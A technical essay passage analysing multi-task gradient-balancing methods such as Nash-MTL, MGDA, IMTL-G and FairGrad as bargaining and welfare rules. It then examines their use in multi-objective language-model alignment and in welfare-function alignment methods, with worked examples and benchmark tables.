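Navon and colleagues consider the first three axioms natural for multi-task learning, but not the fourth. It discards the length of each gradient, which indicates how much a step can lower that task's loss. They defend the axiom because without it a single large gradient can dominate the step. In a toy problem where one loss was on a much larger scale than the other, the plain sum and PCGrad mostly ended at points that favored the larger loss, MGDA favored the smaller one, and Nash-MTL ended at balanced points.

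The paper's second piece of evidence is a baseline that minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which also ignores the losses' units. It did better on the molecular benchmark than most specialized methods. But uncertainty weighting with optimal noise levels has the same objective, so the result supports ignoring units, not Nash's rule as a whole. The baseline's results were also very uneven. It had the lowest error of all the multi-task methods on six of the 11 properties and beat separate models on five of those six, but its error on the dipole moment was 4.6 times that of a separate model.

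When the losses stand for people's preferences, the fourth axiom is easier to defend, because we cannot infer the unit or zero of people's utility from their choices. But the axiom also rules out using real differences in intensity. If A barely cares about a change and B cares a great deal, Nash's rule cannot take that into account, even if the developer has good evidence of it.

The axiom also has a stronger effect in training than in Nash's original problem. Replacing a loss with its square root or logarithm only multiplies its gradient at any given point by a positive number, so Nash-MTL takes the same step. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) aims for this stronger invariance.

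Because Nash-MTL ignores gradient length, it also avoids a weakness of MGDA, in which a task with a nearly zero gradient limits how much the others can gain. Suppose the gradients of A and B are perpendicular and have lengths 0.1 and 10. MGDA gives A 10,000 times B's weight, and B gains only as much as A. Nash-MTL gives A 100 times B's weight, and B gains 100 times as much as A. A task whose gradient is exactly zero is still a problem for Nash-MTL, because its gain is zero for every step, which makes the product of gains zero too.

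### Where the run ends

With two objectives, the solution is the sum of the two gradients, each scaled to length one. This step bisects the angle between the gradients, and each objective gains in proportion to the length of its unscaled gradient.

In the running example, the length of each stakeholder's gradient is the distance from the model to that stakeholder's ideal. A small step along the bisector shortens both distances by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. At (2, 5) the distances are about 5.39 and 9.43, a difference of 4.05. On the line between the ideals, the distances are x and 10 − x, so the run ends where 10 − 2x = 4.05, at x ≈ 2.98.

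Nash's rule can also be applied once, to the whole run. The utilities are then the total reductions in loss, and the developer maximizes

(14.5 − x²/2)(44.5 − (10 − x)²/2),

which is highest at x ≈ 3.14.

| Rule | x | Total gains of A and B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 2 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 156 |
| Nash-MTL | 2.98 | 10.1 and 19.8 | 200 |
| One bargain over final losses | 3.14 | 9.6 and 20.9 | 201 |
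| PCGrad | 3.6 | 8.0 and 24.1 | 193 |
| Plain sum | 5 | 2 and 32 | 64 |

The two Nash results differ because Nash's solution lacks the step-by-step property that Kalai's has, so maximizing the product of gains at every step does not maximize it overall. The difference is tiny here, but it could be larger in a deep network.

### What happens if the parties disagree

The disagreement point matters because a party with a better fallback can demand more. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players may improve their disagreement points for this reason. If A could get a loss of 8 without an agreement, instead of 14.5, a single bargain over final losses would give x ≈ 2.4 instead of 3.14, even though neither stakeholder's preferences had changed.

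Nash-MTL always uses the current model as the fallback, which makes sense if training would stop without an agreement. But stakeholders might have other alternatives, such as a separate model for each group, and the method doesn't account for these.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead uses an approximate Nash equilibrium as the fallback. The first phase of training looks for this equilibrium, in which each objective controls its own block of parameters and none can lower its loss by changing that block alone. Bargaining starts from that point in the second phase. This fallback is closer to what would happen without cooperation, but it makes the result depend on which objective controls which parameters.

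### Equal projections

IMTL-G, short for impartial multi-task learning, is the method most similar to Nash-MTL. It takes a step that makes the same angle with every gradient, so each objective gains the same fraction of what a step along its own gradient would give it. With two objectives, the step's direction is again the bisector, and IMTL-G also ends at x ≈ 2.98.

With three or more objectives the methods differ. Navon and colleagues point out that IMTL-G satisfies all of Nash's axioms except Pareto optimality, so it may give up gains for the sake of equality. Suppose there are three gradients of length one: (0.8, 0.6, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Steps of length one then bring these gains:

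| Rule | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMTL-G | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| MGDA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Plain sum | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

MGDA and Nash-MTL are both better than IMTL-G for every objective. IMTL-G holds the third objective back to the level of the others without helping them. Philosophers call this leveling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Moving from Nash-MTL's step to MGDA's would raise the first two gains by about 2.5 percent each and lower the third by 12 percent. Under a proportional rule, that change is not an improvement.

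IMTL-G rescales its weights to sum to one, which reverses the step if their original sum was negative. Hu and colleagues give an example with three gradients of unequal length in which the step conflicts with all three, so every loss rises.

### Unequal bargaining power

The symmetry axiom rules out giving one party more influence than another. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, drop it. Each objective gets a bargaining power pᵢ, the powers sum to one, and the step maximizes

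p₁ log(g₁ · d) + … + pₘ log(gₘ · d).

With bargaining powers p, the condition on the weights becomes GᵀGα = p/α. If task B has twice task A's power, a one percent change in B's gain counts as much as a two percent change in A's. Unlike the weights in a fixed sum, these powers keep their meaning when the units of a loss change.

Shamsian and colleagues tested fixed powers on pictures of two digits, with one task per digit. Eleven runs with different powers reached a wide range of tradeoffs between the two accuracies, while repeated runs of Nash-MTL all reached similar tradeoffs.

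Unequal power can represent groups of different sizes. If a second person joins with B's ideal, giving each person one factor in the product is the same as giving B's side twice A's power, and the run ends at x ≈ 3.5 instead of 2.98. With nine people at B's ideal, it ends at x ≈ 4.4, where A's loss is about 9.8. Group size therefore affects the result, unlike in MGDA, but a short enough step never raises A's loss, however large the majority.

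AuxiNash, by Shamsian and colleagues, learns the powers during training. It has one main task, and the other, auxiliary tasks are there only to help with it. Every 25 steps, the algorithm adjusts the powers to lower the main task's loss on a fresh batch of data. In a small regression problem, it learned to ignore a harmful auxiliary task. This is sensible when the auxiliary tasks don't matter in themselves. If the tasks represented people, the same rule would give each person influence only to the extent that this benefits one favored person.

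### One family for three rules

Ban and Ji take their family of rules for one-step gains, which includes the sum, the product and the minimum, from research on sharing capacity in communication networks. Their method, FairGrad, maximizes the sum over objectives of

(gᵢ · d)^(1 − a)/(1 − a),

where a, usually written α, is at least zero. (The letter a avoids confusion with the weights above.) At a = 1 the formula is undefined, and the logarithm takes its place. Each gradient's weight is its gain raised to the power −a, so a higher a shifts weight toward the objectives that gain least.

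Hu and colleagues describe the same family with power means. They raise the gains to the power p, average them, and take the p-th root, where p = 1 − a. The table shows how each rule treats gains of 1 for A and 4 for B, and where its run ends in the running example.

| a | p | Rule | Weights of A and B | Power mean of 1 and 4 | Final x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Plain sum | 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
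| 1 | 0 | Nash-MTL | 4 to 1 | 2 | 2.98 |
| 2 | −1 | Harmonic mean | 16 to 1 | 1.6 | about 2.6 |
| ∞ | −∞ | MGDA | all on A | 1 | 2 |

The family makes the choice of rule explicit, since a developer has to pick a value for the parameter a and can be asked to justify it. But raising a gives more priority to whoever gains least from the next step. In the running example, that is stakeholder A, who was better off to begin with.

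Ban and Ji tried several values of a on Cityscapes, the street-scene benchmark. Raising a from 1 to 10 lowered the relative depth error from 33.1 to 28.1, close to the 27.8 of a model trained on depth alone. But the score for labeling the parts of the image fell from 75.9 to 62.8, far below the 74.0 of a model trained only on that task, even though the rule with a = 10 is more egalitarian about steps.

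PCGrad and uncertainty weighting have no place in the family, because neither sets its weights by the one-step gains alone.

Uncertainty weighting does fit a similar formula, which Ban and Ji apply to the losses themselves. They replace each loss L with L^(1 − a)/(1 − a) and minimize the sum. As a approaches 1, this becomes the sum of the logarithms, the objective of optimal uncertainty weighting. They call the transformed losses fair too, but a positive a now has the opposite effect and favors the party that is already better off, while only a negative a protects the worst-off party. With a = 0.5, the value they use throughout, a loss of 10 gets twice the weight of a loss of 40.

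The transformation improved the benchmark scores even though it shifts weight toward lower losses. On Cityscapes, the average performance drop relative to separate models fell from 22.6 to 10.9 percent for the plain sum and from 44.1 to 9.9 percent for MGDA.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Two benchmarks have shaped the reputation of these methods. QM9 contains about 130,000 small molecules, and the network predicts 11 of their properties. Navon and colleagues put all the properties on a common scale, then trained on 110,000 molecules. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs labeled with 40 face attributes. The score is again the average percentage drop relative to separate models.

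The table includes some methods not yet described. Random weighting draws the task weights at random. Dynamic weight average sets them by how fast each loss has been changing. CAGrad considers steps close to the average gradient and picks the one that maximizes the smallest gain of any task. FAMO tries to lower all losses by the same percentage. PIVRG, from *Revisiting Fairness in Multitask Learning* (2025), resembles FairGrad with a = 2 but gives extra weight to the tasks that are furthest behind their separate models. The column for the worst property is calculated from the published errors for each property.

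| Method | QM9, average drop (%) | QM9, worst property (%) | CelebA, average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 177.6 | 934 | 4.15 |
| Random weighting | 203.8 | 1,067 | 1.46 |
| Dynamic weight average | 175.3 | 914 | 3.20 |
| Sum of logarithms | 77.8 | 361 | 7.20 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 108.0 | 476 | 3.23 |
| MGDA | 120.5 | 541 | 14.85 |
| PCGrad | 125.7 | 685 | 3.17 |
| CAGrad | 112.8 | 539 | 2.48 |
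| IMTL-G | 77.2 | 249 | 0.84 |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0 | 382 | 2.84 |
| FAMO | 58.5 | 225 | 1.21 |
| FairGrad | 57.9 | 328 | 0.37 |
| PIVRG | 33.6 | 181 | −0.96 |

Nash-MTL had the best QM9 average when it appeared in 2022, but later methods have overtaken it. The scores are averages over three runs, and later papers mostly copied them from earlier ones. The plain sum in the table uses equal weights, which makes it a weak baseline, as Yang and colleagues showed by searching for weights.

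An average drop is a utilitarian score that measures each task in units of its separate model's performance, so it can improve while the worst-served task gets worse. Nash-MTL beats IMTL-G on the QM9 average, but its error on its worst property, the spatial extent of the electrons, is 382 percent above a separate model's, compared with 249 percent for IMTL-G. On CelebA, random weights beat Nash-MTL, MGDA and PCGrad, although random weighting follows no principle of fairness.

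The average also influences training. Navon and colleagues used it to choose the learning rate on QM9 and to decide when to stop. Ban and Ji chose the fairness parameter a by trying 1, 2, 5 and 10 and then refining the best value in steps of 0.1. Choosing a fairness parameter because it gives the best average means using a utilitarian standard to decide how egalitarian the steps should be.

*Revisiting Fairness in Multitask Learning* proposes measuring fairness by the variance of the performance drops across tasks. On QM9, Nash-MTL has a smaller average drop than IMTL-G but a larger variance, about 10,400 compared with 3,300. The variance is a useful addition to the average, but it would be zero for a model with equally large drops on every task.

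Many papers also report each method's average rank across tasks. This amounts to a Borda count in which the tasks vote on the methods, so the result can depend on which other methods are compared. For example, PCGrad and uncertainty weighting each have the same errors on QM9 in three tables, but their order by average rank changes. PCGrad had the better average rank in Navon and colleagues' table, 5.0 against 5.3. In Ban and Ji's table, which added FAMO and FairGrad, uncertainty weighting was ahead, 6.18 against 6.36. In the table that added PIVRG, the two methods tied at 7.27.

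## Gradient balancing in language-model alignment

Researchers compare gradient-balancing methods on benchmarks such as QM9, where nobody has a stake in the tasks. They have also used these methods to train language models on preference data, usually after changing how the gradients are scaled. Each such change affects how the method divides gains between objectives.

### MGDA-Decoupled and equal losses

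Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that training on one pooled dataset is unfair because if most annotators prioritize helpfulness and a minority prioritizes harmlessness, the model will reflect the majority. They consider separate datasets with fixed weights still procedurally unfair to objectives that are hard to optimize.

Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss and finds the weights c that make the average of these scaled gradients as short as possible. It then applies the weights to the original gradients:

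d = c₁g₁ + … + cₘgₘ.

The method gives an objective a large weight if its gradient is short relative to its remaining loss. Vári-Kakas and colleagues treat the ratio of loss to gradient length as a rough estimate of the distance to the objective's optimum, so the method prioritizes objectives that seem far from their optima.

The first test of MGDA-Decoupled used two losses with two parameters and a shared optimum. One loss is a simple bowl and the other a steep, curved valley. MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal fixed weights. Plain MGDA stalled on the valley floor, where the second loss's gradient vanishes. Since both losses can reach zero at the same point, the test measures speed but not how the method settles a conflict between losses.

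The formula does determine how it settles one. Suppose the gradients of A and B point in opposite directions. The shortest average of the scaled gradients is then zero, which requires

c_A|g_A|/L_A = c_B|g_B|/L_B.

Each objective's pull on the model, c|g|, is therefore proportional to its loss. The update favors the objective with the higher loss, and training stops only where the losses are equal, as long as neither gradient vanishes.

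In the running example, the weights at (2, 5) are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the reverse of plain MGDA's. The run ends at x = 5, with a loss of 12.5 for each. A's loss falls from 14.5 to about 12.2 on the way and then rises, so the method lacks MGDA's guarantee that a short step harms nobody. Instead of equalizing gains, it follows the Rawlsian rule of giving priority to whoever has the highest loss. Adding more people to B would move the plain sum's endpoint, which is also x = 5 here, but not this method's.

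With DPO, this difference from plain MGDA may be small. The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every DPO loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by equal losses doesn't affect the first step, and equal final losses would also mean equal gains. The losses may also stay close to 0.69. For example, if annotators split 70 to 30 on every comparison, no model can get the average loss below about 0.61. An objective at such a minimum has no gradient but still has a substantial loss, so MGDA-Decoupled would give it nearly all the weight and stall, as plain MGDA does.

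### Small differences on UltraFeedback

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Every answer has ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues turned the ratings for each quality into pairwise comparisons and trained two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

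GPT-4o then compared the new models' answers on about 15,000 test prompts with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table shows the net win rate, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, for overall quality and for the lowest-scoring of the four qualities.

| Method | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst quality | Qwen, overall | Qwen, worst quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.8 | 4.7 | −64.1 | −61.4 |
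| DPO on summed ratings | 14.6 | 4.7 | −62.3 | −58.8 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | 5.2 | −60.1 | −57.4 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | 5.3 | −60.9 | −57.7 |
| MGDA, gradients of equal length | 14.4 | 4.7 | −60.1 | −56.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | 5.6 | −59.4 | −57.1 |

GroupDRO raises the weights of objectives with high losses, without using the angles between gradients. The comparison did not include plain MGDA, so the results don't show whether dividing by the loss helped.

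MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four qualities with both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. With 15,000 prompts, the standard error of a single net win rate is already 0.6 to 0.8 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested significance only against the model before training. For Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled was the only method to improve significantly overall, but that does not make it significantly better than the other methods. For Qwen, every method improved significantly.

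The evaluation standard itself uses a welfare function, because the "best-rated" answer is the one with the highest sum of the four ratings. The worst-quality columns are also hard to interpret because nearly half of Gemma's honesty comparisons were ties, which keeps its net win rate for honesty close to zero whatever the training method.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the objectives may have conflicted too little for the choice of method to matter much. All four sets of comparisons come from the same answers, honesty overlaps with truthfulness, and DPO pulls every objective toward the same reference model. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports a similar result with PCGrad and DPO in models that both interpret and generate images. The gradients of the two tasks were almost perpendicular, so PCGrad had little to remove and took nearly the same steps as summing the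 gradients would.

### GAPO and gains in proportion to slope

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more often, since a model can avoid harm by refusing to answer. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Mistral-7B on these two objectives with reinforcement learning. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p, where p is 1 or 2, and then applies MGDA. They prove that objectives with positive weights gain in proportion to their gradient lengths raised to the power p, whereas plain MGDA gives them equal gains.

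With p = 1, GAPO applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea to each step. An objective gains most from a step along its own gradient, in proportion to |g|, and GAPO maximizes the smallest fraction of that best gain that any objective receives. With two objectives, this gives the same direction as Nash-MTL. With p = 2, both losses in the running example fall by the same percentage at each step, because each gradient's squared length is twice its loss.

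| Method | x | Losses of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 2 | 2 and 32 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 2.98 | 4.4 and 24.7 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 3.6 | 6.6 and 20.3 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 |

Li and colleagues defend the rescaling by arguing that objectives with larger gradients have more left to improve. That is true in the running example, but not for a loss that is high and nearly flat.

They trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 pairs of answers that annotators compared separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the scores on its test prompts:

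| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL adjusts the weights of the rewards during training. MGDA's gains of 5.0 and 4.2 are roughly equal, as the theory predicts. GAPO did better than MGDA on both objectives, so rescaling did more than trade one objective for the other.

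The evidence has several weaknesses. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so a method that exploits their errors would score well. The table has no error bars and no plain weighted sum for comparison. GAPO also computes its weights from only the last layer's gradients to save memory, so the theorem about gains doesn't strictly apply to the whole network. GPT-4o judged GAPO with p = 1 better than Safe RLHF and the version with p = 2, but this separate check covered only 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness.

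A variant called P-GAPO lets users weight the objectives by importance. It scales every gradient to length one and adds them up with these weights. Two opposite gradients then cancel only if their weights are equal, so when two objectives conflict completely, training moves all the way to the ideal of the one with the larger weight. In the running example, weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B lead to A's ideal, whereas minimizing the weighted sum of the losses would lead to x = 4.

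In the experiment, weights from 0.2 to 0.8 did produce a range of compromises, so the length of the run probably helped determine each one. P-GAPO mostly beat weighted sums of rewards at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

### RACO and a weighted sum with a correction

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from weights set by the user, but keeps the weights' usual meaning. Its method, RACO, adapts CAGrad to DPO. It computes the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction that favors the objective gaining least. A constant c below 1 limits the correction's length to a fraction of the sum's length.

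With this limit alone, the correction can still heavily favor the objective the user cares about less. Chen, Li and colleagues found this when they compared training with and without a second limit, which caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the uncapped coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7, capping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction drops from 70 to 40 percent.

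Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, any point the method converges to is a stationary point of the weighted sum of losses. The final result therefore follows weighted utilitarianism, and giving priority to the objective that gains least affects only the path to that result. In the running example, RACO ends at the same point as minimizing the weighted sum. In a neural network, the path can still matter because it determines which of many stationary points the run reaches.

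The first experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts. One objective was quality as judged by annotators, and the other was conciseness, which always favored the shorter summary. The two objectives favored different summaries in 60 percent of the 92,858 pairs. With unequal weights, plain weighted DPO and a method called AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other. RACO improved both and had the best tradeoffs across five settings of the weights. A theorem about final results can't explain this advantage, so the advantage must come from the path training took or from stopping before convergence.

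The safety experiments used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and four versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness before helpfulness, judged RACO's answers against those of the two baselines. RACO's eight win rates ranged from 47 to 71 percent with equal weights, and from 53 to 77 percent with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness.

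All of these percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, with ties counted as half. With so few prompts, a win rate must exceed about 61 percent to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only two of the eight results with equal weights exceed that level, and four of the eight with a weight of 0.8. The constant c, chosen by a search, also varied from 0.4 to 0.8 between models.

### PAMA and a veto over every choice

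MGDA sets its weights from the inner products between the gradients. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) estimate that this calculation would take about 10¹² operations per update for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that computing the weights added negligible overhead for four objectives and models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. But memory becomes a problem in larger models, as GAPO's use of the last layer shows.

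PAMA needs less computation because it balances advantages instead of gradients. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a choice, such as the next word, is how much better it turns out than the model's average. PAMA computes one advantage per objective and sets negative ones to zero. It then takes the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest of these values.

If a word has advantages of 3 and 1 on two objectives, training reinforces it with a strength of 1. If the advantages are 3 and −0.5, the strength is 0. This combines a maximin rule with a veto, applied to each choice of word rather than to the finished model, so even a slightly negative advantage on one objective cancels any benefit to the others. The rule compares advantages in their raw units, so rescaling one reward can change which objective sets the strength. Because the rule discards negative advantages, training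 never directly discourages a word that is bad for every objective.

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with an approximation of MGDA. They trained GPT-2, a model with 125 million parameters, to write long, positive film reviews. PAMA had the highest test rewards for both sentiment (2.32, against 1.62 for the weighted sum) and length (1.42, against 1.23). They repeated the training comparison with eight random seeds.

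The larger models had only one seed each. With LLaMA-2 7B, PAMA had the best harmlessness reward, 0.44 against −0.13 for the weighted sum and −0.28 for the MGDA approximation. But it had the worst length reward, 3.14 against 5.35 for the weighted sum and 9.08 for the MGDA approximation. He and Maghsudi describe this as a favorable tradeoff, but a stakeholder who wanted long answers would disagree. The MGDA approximation also kept the negative advantages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the maximin rule from that of discarding them.

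Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *Beyond Compromise*, arguing that refusing to harm any objective leaves models stuck in poor compromises. When a choice harms one objective and benefits the rest, their method discounts the harm more as the benefit to the others grows.

This protects the losing side less than utilitarianism does. Suppose a choice has advantages of 1.5 for A and −2 for B, with equal weights. The total is −0.5, so a utilitarian would reject it. When the temperature, which controls the discount, is set to 1, the method counts only 36 percent of B's loss and reinforces the choice.

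Tan and colleagues intend the sacrifice to be temporary, and in their main test neither objective ended up worse off. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an AI judge gave their method average scores of 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. Temporary losses are easier to accept when the objectives are qualities of the same answer. If the objectives were people, those who lost out would want a guarantee of later compensation, which the method doesn't provide.

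### Different models, different results

The developers of the winning method ran each of these comparisons. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) also propose a method, but they tested nine existing ones, including weighted sums, MGDA, Nash-MTL and PAMA, under the same conditions. The task was to solve mathematical problems accurately, concisely and clearly.

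With Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers became shorter and clearer under nearly every method, but accuracy fell from its peak. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same training procedure, almost every method improved all three objectives, and only the weighted sum lost accuracy. PAMA failed to learn with either model, and its veto may be part of the reason. If three advantages were independent and each positive half the time, the veto would let training reinforce only one choice in eight.

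The choice of model thus mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. Lu and Jiang also found that accuracy could fall even when the gradients did not strongly conflict. They show that a small update improves an objective if, across the model's own answers, that objective's reward is positively correlated with the combined score. Brevity is easier to learn than correct mathematics, so it can dominate the combined score and leave accuracy weakly or negatively correlated with it.

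Their own method, COVER, keeps the fixed weights and raises an objective's weight only if this connection becomes too weak. In welfare terms, it is a weighted sum with a minimum level of attention for each objective. Final accuracy was 43.5 percent with COVER, compared with 35.8 percent with the plain weighted sum.

### Whose preferences the objectives represent

The objectives in these experiments are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction following, quality, faithfulness, accuracy, clarity, humor, positive sentiment, conciseness and length. None of them is a person or group. The reward for conciseness and length is a formula. For most of the others, it comes from one shared set of ratings or from a reward model trained on those ratings.

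The gradient rule therefore acts after the annotators' judgments have been combined into each objective, where their disagreements are no longer visible. Suppose 70 percent of annotators consider blunt medical advice helpful and 30 percent consider it harmful. If there is only one objective for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both will mostly reflect the 70 percent. MGDA can then divide gains equally between helpfulness and harmlessness while the minority loses on both.

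Vári-Kakas and colleagues open with an example in which a majority prioritizes helpfulness and a minority prioritizes harmlessness. The two kinds of fairness look alike in this example because protecting harmlessness also protects the minority. This is true only because each group cares mainly about one quality and everyone agrees on what that quality means. Real groups usually want some of each quality and may define them differently. Treating the qualities equally would also give a minority of 10 percent as much influence as the other 90 percent, which needs a separate justification.

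A brief search found no study that applies one of these gradient rules to language-model objectives representing different groups of people. Hu and colleagues' federated experiment treated clients as objectives, but the clients' data were photographs, not preferences. The closest work on language models is *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026), where several clients train together, each with its own weights for a common set of objectives. It distinguishes conflict between clients from conflict among one client's objectives, and groups clients into clusters to limit the former. But its goal is a shared starting point that each client can adapt with little data, so the clients do not have to use the same final model.

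## Alignment methods that state their welfare function

In another line of alignment research, each objective does represent a party with its own preferences. These methods estimate each party's utility from that party's own comparisons, then seek one model that maximizes a named welfare function of the parties' expected utilities. The function scores the finished model's behavior, so nobody has to infer from the training steps which principle the method applies.

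### What pooling does to a minority

Ordinary RLHF also produces one model for everybody, but it ignores who made which comparison. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this model gives everyone the same expected utility as a lottery that picks one labeler at random for each question and answers as that person would. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in known features of the answers, that training questions are representative of later ones, and that the model samples answers with the probabilities its fitted reward implies.

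The equivalence is easy to see with a single question, because training adjusts the model's probability of choosing an answer until it matches the share of comparisons that favor that answer. Suppose 100 people compare a blunt answer with a cautious one. Seventy prefer the blunt answer by 1 unit of utility, and thirty prefer the cautious one by 4 units. Utilities in the table are relative to choosing between the answers at random.

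| Method | Chance of the blunt answer | Each majority member | Each minority member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 100% | +0.5 | −2 | −25 |
| Pooled RLHF, labelers never err | 70% | +0.2 | −0.8 | −10 |
| Pooled RLHF, standard noise | 52% | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.9 |
| Utilitarian optimum | 0% | −0.5 | +2 | +25 |

In the standard statistical model, someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit chooses it 73 percent of the time, and someone who prefers it by 4 units chooses it 98 percent of the time. Strong preferences therefore count for a little more than weak ones. But the minority, whose preference is four times as strong, never gets four times the influence, because a labeler can't choose an answer more than 100 percent of the time.

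Pooling can be less harsh on minorities than utilitarianism is. If the thirty people cared only as much as the seventy, the utilitarian optimum would be to give the blunt answer every time, leaving each minority member at −0.5. Pooled RLHF with labelers who never err would leave them at −0.2, because the model would still give the minority's preferred answer 30 percent of the time. The minority loses this benefit if the developer makes the model always pick the answer with the higher fitted reward.

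Wojtowicz and colleagues take a weighted sum of utilities as their benchmark, citing Harsanyi's theorem. They prove that the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total, even when labelers never err. In the worst cases, as in the table, a few people with strong preferences are opposed by a large, nearly indifferent majority. They then estimate individual preferences from four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. This pattern is not prominent in those datasets, and the lottery loses only a limited part of the attainable total.

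Another of their results separates the two standards more sharply. Giving slightly more weight to one person's answer to one question may raise or lower total welfare. At the pooled RLHF solution, these effects average zero over the training data, but individual effects can be large. If the developer has chosen the weights to maximize total welfare, every effect is zero. Finding such weights requires knowing who gave each answer. With that information, a developer can weight people differently on each question and reach the model that fits any chosen weighted average of their preferences.

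### A compromise or a coin toss

Keeping track of which party is which lets a method apply a welfare function other than the sum. In the earlier example from Zhong and colleagues, one party's rewards for the three alternatives are 1, ½ and 0, and the other's are 0, ½ and 1. The Nash and egalitarian functions both rank the middle alternative highest. This looks like a clear case where stating the rule helps.

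But a coin toss between the two extremes also gives each party an expected reward of ½. Whether the compromise is better depends on whether the welfare function scores the parties' expected rewards before the toss or each possible outcome after it.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Minimum before the draw | Average minimum after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle alternative | ½ and ½ | ½ | ½ |
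| Coin toss between the extremes | ½ and ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Random choice among all three | ½ and ½ | ½ | 1/6 |
| Always the first alternative | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the rewards ranks the policies the same way. A pooled reward model assigns the same reward to all three alternatives, so a model that samples according to that reward chooses among them at random. This random choice is as good as the compromise if outcomes are judged before the draw. Pooling fails in the example only if the developer judges outcomes after the draw, or if the model settles on one of the extremes.

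The tie occurs because the compromise gives each party exactly ½. If it gave each party 0.4, the coin toss would win when judged before the draw, but the compromise would still win when judged after it. At 0.6, the compromise would win in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues apply the welfare function before the draw. Their example has a single winner under the Nash and egalitarian functions because their reward-based method considers only deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. This restriction does not guarantee a single winner when there is more than one prompt. Suppose two equally common prompts each offer the same three alternatives. A deterministic policy can give the first party its favorite on one prompt and the second party its favorite on the other. Each party then has an average reward of ½, so the policy ties with the compromise.

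Taking turns may be fair if both questions matter equally and the same people ask both. Repetition also makes a coin toss easier to accept. If the model tosses a new coin for each of 100 questions, each party will usually win between 40 and 60 of them. If the developer tosses one coin to decide which model to release, one party loses on every question. Each party's expected share of wins is the same in both cases, so a developer who cares about the difference has to specify whether an outcome is a single answer, a user's whole experience with the model, or the release of the model.

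### Learning rewards and allowing for error

The parties' rewards are unknown in practice, and a welfare function applied to bad estimates can pick a bad policy. Zhong and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons labeled by party, where a party is a person or a group with lasting preferences.
2. Estimate all the parties' rewards together. Each reward is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, and the method assumes that the parties differ along only r underlying dimensions, with r much smaller than d.
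3. Construct a set of plausible rewards for each party, given the limited data.
4. For every policy, compute the lowest welfare that any combination of plausible rewards would give it, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

The last step makes the method cautious about answers that the data say little about. With probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most a constant times

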